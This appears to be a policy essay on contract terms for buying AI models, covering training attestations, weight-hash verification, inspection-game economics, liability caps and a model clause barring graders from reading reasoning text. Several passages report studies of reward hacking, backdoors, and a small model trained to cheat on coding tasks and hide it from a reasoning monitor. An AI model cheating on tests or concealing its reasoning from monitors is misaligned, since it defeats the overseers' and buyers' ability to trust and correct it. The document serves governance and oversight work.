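In the most ambitious proposal, Petrie and colleagues suggest enclosing each AI chip with a second processor that monitors everything it does. A group of such chips could jointly certify that nobody had used them to train a model above a certain size. This is still only a proposal, and it would not cover chips outside the group. For now, an assessor can compare the computing recorded for known training runs with the developer's total computing use. This could reveal a large missing run but probably not a short one.

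An auditor can also look for traces of training in the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether a developer used particular prompts for reinforcement learning. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and the method assumes that the starting model is public. Prompts that the starting model could already handle leave only a faint trace. A buyer of a closed frontier model usually has no access to the starting model and wouldn't know which prompts to suspect.

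The starting model may also have hidden flaws, especially if it came from another company. *Atlas* addresses this by including in each record the hash of the previous one, so that a checker can follow the chain back through earlier stages. If the chain begins with a downloaded model that has no training record, the checker cannot trace how that model was trained. The chain would also have to branch to include older models, because developers train new models on text that older ones wrote.

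A complete history would still not prove that the starting model was safe. Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. They propose holding back any model without enough evidence until someone has reviewed it. Their paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. The reviewer would also need a way to find the flaw, and the auditing games showed that searching for flaws can be unreliable.

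### Whether the buyer gets the attested model

A buyer who connects to a model over the internet receives only its answers and can't compute a hash of its weights from them. The seller might switch to a cheaper model, or replace the model in an update and forget to tell anyone. The seller might also compress the weights to make the model run faster, which is common and often harmless. But compression changes the hash, and CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone alters a model this way. The new attestation should link the compressed version to the original.

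A buyer who runs the model on its own computers can solve the problem by checking the hash just before loading the files. There are three proposals for everyone else.

Trusted hardware is the technical proof closest to everyday use. The processor that runs the model signs each answer together with the hash of the weights, and the buyer compares this hash with the one in the training attestation. Suitable chips are already on sale, but the company running the model has to turn the feature on and share the signed records. The buyer also has to trust that the company hasn't tampered with the hardware.

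Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on trusted hardware. They are much faster to produce than proofs of training because they cover only one pass through the model for each token. Still, Allen and colleagues consider the current tools early-stage and not ready to replace ordinary high-volume service. A bank that receives a million answers a month could perhaps ask for a proof of one disputed answer, but not of all of them.

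The third proposal, also described by Allen and colleagues, is a statistical check. The company commits to the weights once, and then to the model's internal activity each time it answers. The buyer picks a random point in the output and traces it back through the layers, checking that the activity in each layer fits the committed weights. The check adds only milliseconds. It can catch a company that runs a different model from the one it committed to, because different models have different internal activity. Researchers have not yet made it secure against a company that invents false activity to pass.

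Whichever method the parties choose, the duty should apply to each response, because products such as Claude Fable 5.1 pass some requests to another model:

> Each response shall come with a signed record of the hash of the weights that produced it. The Developer warrants that Schedule E lists every such hash and links it to the training attestation for that version.

The federal AI clause already requires a summary that includes which model an agent used, but the agency has to take the contractor's word for it. A signed hash would let the agency check. If the model runs on a cloud platform, the platform's operator has to produce the signature, so the buyer needs the operator, as well as the developer, to promise to provide it.

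## Remedies, incentives and a worked clause

Proving a breach does a buyer little good if the breach costs the developer nothing. How much a breach needs to cost the developer depends on how likely the buyer is to discover it.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting a legal duty they have an incentive to breach. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied inspection games to tax audits, pollution and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014).

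*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest result. A company that cares only about money complies if

$$k < \rho(F + L)$$

where $k$ is the cost of complying, $\rho$ is the chance that the inspector detects a breach, $F$ is the penalty and $L$ is any other loss from getting caught. This is Scott and Triantis's condition for the veneer seller, except that it adds the other losses and assumes no court ever holds a compliant company liable by mistake.

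A hypothetical bank pays $2 million a year for a model. Its contract provides a 20% refund, or $400,000, if graders received the model's reasoning text. Withholding that text from graders would cost the developer $300,000, because it would have to rebuild some training environments. If $L$ is zero, the developer complies only if it thinks the bank has more than a 75% chance of catching a breach.

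An ordinary compliance audit might not be very effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching a particular faulty safeguard is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. The developer would expect to lose $128,000 or $274,000, respectively, so it would still save money by breaking the promise. Checking a random sample of 3,000 training episodes works better because it has about a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.1% of episodes. This raises the expected loss to $380,000.

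The bank has a decision to make too, because inspections cost money. If the developer always complied, the bank would stop inspecting, and then the developer would stop complying. The game settles where each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent. If an inspection costs the bank $a$ = $50,000 and always finds a breach, those rates are

$$p = \frac{k}{F} = \frac{300{,}000}{400{,}000} = 75\%, \qquad q = \frac{a}{F} = \frac{50{,}000}{400{,}000} = 12.5\%$$

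where $p$ is the chance that the bank inspects and $q$ is the chance that the developer breaks the promise.

Doubling the refund would halve the chance of an inspection, because the bank could deter the developer with fewer of them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies these games to the oversight of AI, calls this the "paradox of penalties". If the penalty were a fine paid to someone else, the breach rate would stay at 12.5%. Here it falls to 6.25%, because the bank receives the money and so has more reason to inspect. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties led to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A buyer can avoid the paradox by paying for annual inspections in advance, so that it isn't tempted to skip them.

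### How a liability cap can make the promise worthless

Now suppose the customer is a small insurer that pays $200,000 a year. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap. If that cap applies, the developer can lose at most $200,000 by breaking a promise that would cost $300,000 to keep. If it faced no other losses, it would break the promise even if it were certain to get caught.

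Federal orders can be much smaller. GSA's price list for AI tools, *Buy SI*, offered Google's Gemini to an entire agency for $0.47 in November 2026, and xAI's Grok for $0.42. If a contract limited liability to 25% of the Gemini order, as the federal AI clause does for decommissioning costs, the developer would owe at most about 12 cents. GSA sells Claude and ChatGPT at discounted usage rates instead, so those orders could be worth far more.

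Anthropic's standard terms also exclude the cost of buying a substitute, which could be the main expense for a bank that has to stop using a model. OpenAI's agreement lifts its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Under those terms, a developer that knowingly gave graders reasoning text might owe more than a year's fees, but one that did so by accident probably would not. Neither company's standard warranties mention rewards or graders, so a buyer has to negotiate both a promise about them and an exception to the cap.

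### Losses outside the contract

A real developer could lose more than one refund. A training run serves every customer, so the developer pays the $300,000 once but could owe money to everyone who has the same warranty. With 50 customers like the insurer, it could owe $10 million, and even a 5% chance of detection would make complying worthwhile. This deterrent works only if all the customers learn of the breach, so the contract should let a buyer announce that one occurred, without publishing the evidence. The developer might also lose renewals and future sales, though nobody has good figures for how much business a developer would lose over a training fault.

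Companies also comply for reasons that the simple model leaves out. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note that many people and firms follow regulations even when inspections are rare. They tested one explanation in a laboratory, where participants moved between a strictly inspected group and a leniently inspected one depending on their compliance record. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. A contract could still copy this arrangement easily, for example by halving the next sample after a clean inspection and doubling it after a breach.

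*Fraud in the DoD* examines 511 cases of fraud against the US Defense Department between 1995 and 2018, with $13.5 billion in fines, and finds little or no relationship between the fines and later fraud by contractors. The data cover only detected fraud, so tougher enforcement could have both raised the fines and uncovered more cases, which could hide a deterrent effect. Even so, a buyer probably shouldn't count on a large penalty to make up for weak inspection.

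### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness for a training clause |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | The buyer doesn't have to sue to get its money back | It covers only the sum withheld |
| Price cut | The buyer can keep using the model | The parties have to agree how much less the model is worth |
| Liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance) | The buyer doesn't have to prove its loss | A court may reject the sum as a penalty |
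| Suspension | It stops further harm quickly | The buyer loses the service |
| Termination | The buyer owes nothing for future service | It doesn't compensate for past harm |
| Retraining | It might fix the model | It is very expensive and may not work |

Withholding part of the payment works well for a finished model. The bank could pay 80% of the first year's fee to the developer and put the other 20% in escrow until the first inspection ends. OpenAI's agreement makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement itself provides otherwise, so a buyer that wants a refund or a price cut has to write it into the contract.

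The rule against penalties limits how far a buyer can make up for weak detection with a larger payment. Suppose a breach costs the bank $400,000 and has a 50% chance of detection. The developer would have to pay $800,000 when caught for its expected payment to equal that loss. But US courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of the buyer's loss, so a court could strike out the $800,000 and leave the bank to prove what it actually lost.

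The bank still needs a basis for its forecast. If it can't trust the model's reasoning text, it will need staff to check more of the model's actions. It can estimate the cost of those staff before signing, and the contract should record that estimate.

Federal agencies have less freedom to use liquidated damages. FAR's *11.501 Policy* allows them only where timely performance matters and the damage would be hard to estimate or prove. The standard clause, FAR's *52.211-11 Liquidated Damages-Supplies, Services, or Research and Development* (2026), sets a sum for each calendar day of delay. It doesn't cover a false statement about training, so an agency would do better to negotiate a price cut. If the contractor knew the statement was false, the government may also be able to recover three times its loss under the False Claims Act.

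For ordinary software failures, National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends credits against the bill and, after repeated failures, "step-in rights" that let the customer take specified actions itself. Credits adapt easily to promises about training, but step-in rights do not, because a customer such as a bank cannot take over a developer's training run.

Suspension and termination both hurt a buyer that depends on the model, and they come late. Tillipman points out that by the time a developer terminates a contract to stop a government from misusing its model, the misuse has already happened. Similarly, a bank may have let the model handle a million payments before it terminates.

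Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms, a party in material breach has 30 days to cure it before the other party can terminate for the breach. A developer might argue that it had cured a false training warranty by fixing the grader for its next model. The contract should rule out that argument. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time anyway, but grounds for termination matter more under an OpenAI contract with a minimum spend, because a customer that terminates for cause doesn't immediately owe the rest of the minimum.

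### Whether a trained model can be cured

The most complete remedy would be to retrain from a snapshot taken before the fault. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to study its accidental grading, but one customer's contract is unlikely to justify repeating a frontier run. The new run might also inherit the problem. Redwood Research expects such faults to be hard to fix in later models, because developers train those models partly on the outputs of earlier, flawed ones.

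Extra training is a cheaper option. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict what it does next. The model makes $n$ attempts at a task, and the reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\bar{P}_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of that attempt's output, $P_{ii}$ is the probability that the model would produce the output after the attempt's own reasoning, and $\bar{P}_i$ is the average of that probability over the reasoning from all $n$ attempts.

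Suppose a model tries twice to write a program that finds a median. In the first attempt, its reasoning mentions copying the four test answers, and it writes a program that copies them. In the second, its reasoning describes sorting. The copying program has a probability of 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the second's. The average is 0.5, so the logarithm of the first probability over the average is $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If both attempts' reasoning were so vague that the program was equally likely after either, the logarithm would be zero. The model therefore gets a higher reward when its reasoning makes clear which program it will write.

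Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model they had trained to cheat at coding tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Attempts that really solved the task | 11.2% | 48.6% |

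Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. The second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, which had become harder to monitor after training to shorten its reasoning. The treatment recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions but only 24% on competition mathematics. These results are promising for a new method, but it left much of the problem unsolved, and a frontier model might respond differently.

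The treatment also creates a drafting problem because it makes the model's score depend on its reasoning. A strict ban on giving graders reasoning text would prohibit one of the few known ways to repair the damage, so the ban needs an exception for this treatment.

A duty to carry out corrective training might deter a developer more than a refund would. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits of a different duty, which is to remove the influence of particular data from a model. In its game-theoretic analysis, an operator that fails the audit pays a fine, and the corrective work makes its model perform worse. For a frontier developer, the lost performance could easily matter more than a capped refund. But every other customer would get the weaker model too, so a single buyer will rarely win such a term. Successful corrective training should reduce what the developer owes from then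 on, but it shouldn't cancel what the developer already owes, because the warranty about the original training would still have been false.

Developers may also replace a model before an audit of it ends. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 alone, and an audit of training records can take months. The contract should keep the inspection going and the money in escrow after a replacement, even though the developer might argue that there is no point in finishing. The bank may already have suffered a loss from using the old model, and the new model may have learned from the old one's outputs. If a replacement ended the audit, a developer could also avoid any inspection by releasing an update. The contract should base the refund on the period in which the bank used the old model.

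### Making disclosure cheaper than silence

Suppose the bank's developer discovers after signing that a grader received reasoning text by accident, and the assessor has a 50% chance of finding this. If the developer reports the fault, it owes the full $400,000 refund. If it stays silent, its expected loss is $200,000. Doubling the refund would double the expected saving from silence, from $200,000 to $400,000. Harsh penalties can therefore encourage concealment if the contract doesn't reward self-reporting.

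Reducing the refund to less than $200,000 for prompt disclosure would fix this. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of such schemes. Inspectors spend less because they don't have to detect the people who come forward, and those people pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

The reduction shouldn't be too generous, though, or the developer will have little reason to prevent faults. Suppose that checking every grader before training costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of an accidental fault from 50% to 10%. For a developer that reports every fault it has, the check saves 40% of the reduced refund on average, which covers its cost only if the reduced refund is at least $125,000. With these figures, a reduced refund between $125,000 and $200,000 encourages both prevention and disclosure, and 8% of the bank's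 fee, or $160,000, is near the middle. Angelucci and Han also favour partial over full leniency, in a model where employers report their employees' misconduct.

The discount has to depend on when the developer found the fault. Because the parties may disagree about that date, the discount should also require the developer to report the fault before an assessor finds it. The contract should require the developer to search for faults, since a developer that never looks will have nothing to report. The discount is probably enforceable under the rule against penalties, because a buyer who hears about a fault early can add monitoring sooner and will usually lose less.

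### A complete clause

This clause forbids graders to receive reasoning text. Its six paragraphs cover the object, condition, evidence, checker, tolerance and consequence, in that order.

> 1. "Model" means the version whose weights have the hash in Schedule A.
> 2. The Developer warrants that no grader in the Model's reinforcement learning received the Model's reasoning text, or any summary, translation or score that another system produced from it.
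> 3. The Developer has searched every grader's inputs for reasoning text. It shall keep those inputs, and the graders' code, until four years after the Buyer stops using the Model.
> 4. Within 60 days of signature, and once a year after that, an assessor whom the Buyer chooses from Schedule B may read a random sample of these records.
> 5. Exposure in up to 0.1% of episodes is not a breach.
> 6. After a breach, the Developer shall refund 20% of the Buyer's fees for using the Model, and the Buyer may terminate without charge. The refund is 8% if the Developer reports the breach within 30 days of discovering it and before an assessor finds it. These sums are the parties' forecast of the Buyer's extra monitoring costs. Paragraphs 3 to 6 survive the Model's retirement and prevail over the Developer's standard terms, including any limit on liability.

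The last sentence stops the standard cap from reducing the refund and protects the clause from later changes to the standard terms, which Anthropic can generally make on 30 days' notice.

The clause would be fairly cheap for a careful developer to comply with. Redwood Research guessed that a process to catch most such faults would take a couple of person-weeks to build, and the records would fit on a few hard drives. The bank's main expense is the assessor. If 50 buyers shared a $1 million audit, each would pay $20,000, which is a reasonable price for protecting a $2 million contract. An insurer that spends $200,000 a year on its contract might decide the audit isn't worth the money.

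### Five ways around it

Suppose the developer rents a training environment from a supplier whose grader runs on the supplier's own servers. The developer sends over each attempt, reasoning included, and gets back a score. Paragraph 2 covers this because it applies to every grader, whoever runs it. Paragraph 3 works less well, because the developer can't keep code it never had. It can control what it sends:

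> The Developer shall remove reasoning text from each attempt before sending it to a grader that another company runs, and shall keep a copy of everything it sends. It need not keep that grader's code.

This requires the developer to add one filter and some storage, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal its code. The buyer gives up the chance to read that code but doesn't need it to confirm that no reasoning left the developer's computers.

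A developer could also define "reasoning" narrowly. If it counts only text in a field with that label, the model could do its thinking in a notes file that graders read. Something similar can happen without any intention to evade the clause. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes think in their output, and that grading this output has affected their reasoning more than the accidental exposures did. A broader definition would help:

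> "Reasoning text" means everything the Model writes during an attempt except its final answer, its commands, and the files and messages that the task requires.

The ban now covers the notes file unless the task requires one. The developer may have to rewrite graders that score a model's notes and could lose some useful feedback. The buyer may have to pay an assessor to decide which files a task required.

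No definition of text can cover reasoning without text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in internal numbers instead of words, among several possible threats to this kind of monitoring. Forbidding graders to read such reasoning would leave the buyer with nothing to read either. The buyer can ask for a warning instead:

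> The Developer shall notify the Buyer before supplying a version that does a substantial part of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. The Buyer may then terminate without charge.

The developer risks losing a customer if it adopts a more efficient design. The buyer may have to choose between a better model and one it can monitor.

Training on another model's outputs is harder to deal with. If a developer breaks the rule with one model and sells a second that learned from the first one's attempts, the second still complies with paragraph 2. The warranty has to reach back further:

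> Paragraphs 2 and 3 also apply to each of the Developer's other models whose outputs it used, directly or through further models, to train the Model. Schedule C lists all known exceptions and any training meant to make reasoning text more informative. The items in Schedule C do not breach paragraph 2.

Without Schedule C, Anthropic and OpenAI could not honestly give this warranty for many of their current models, because both have disclosed exposures in earlier models. The schedule also permits the treatment that Anwar and colleagues tested. This amendment is probably the most expensive for the developer, which would have to search the logs of every older model involved and may not have kept them all. The developer might ask for a higher price or a cut-off date. After reading the schedule, the buyer has to decide whether it still wants the model.

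Finally, paragraph 1 ties the promise to a single hash. If the developer quietly updates the model, the bank has a warranty for a version it no longer uses. OpenAI's standard agreement promises notice of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. The clause therefore has to follow the product:

> "Model" includes every version that answers the Buyer's requests. The Developer repeats the warranty in paragraph 2 for each new version, and shall give the Buyer that version's hash and 30 days' notice. For an urgent security fix, the Developer may give notice up to two days afterwards.

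The developer has to search the new version's records before release and keep the old version running for an extra month, which ties up chips. The bank gets improvements later and has to repeat its own tests for each version. It will also need signed hashes with the model's responses to know whether the developer is keeping this promise.

A bank that can't get all five changes should insist on this last one, because without it the developer can end the whole promise with an update. The bank could give up the warranty on older models and keep only the list of known exceptions. The developer would then have to disclose what it already knows, but not search years of old logs.
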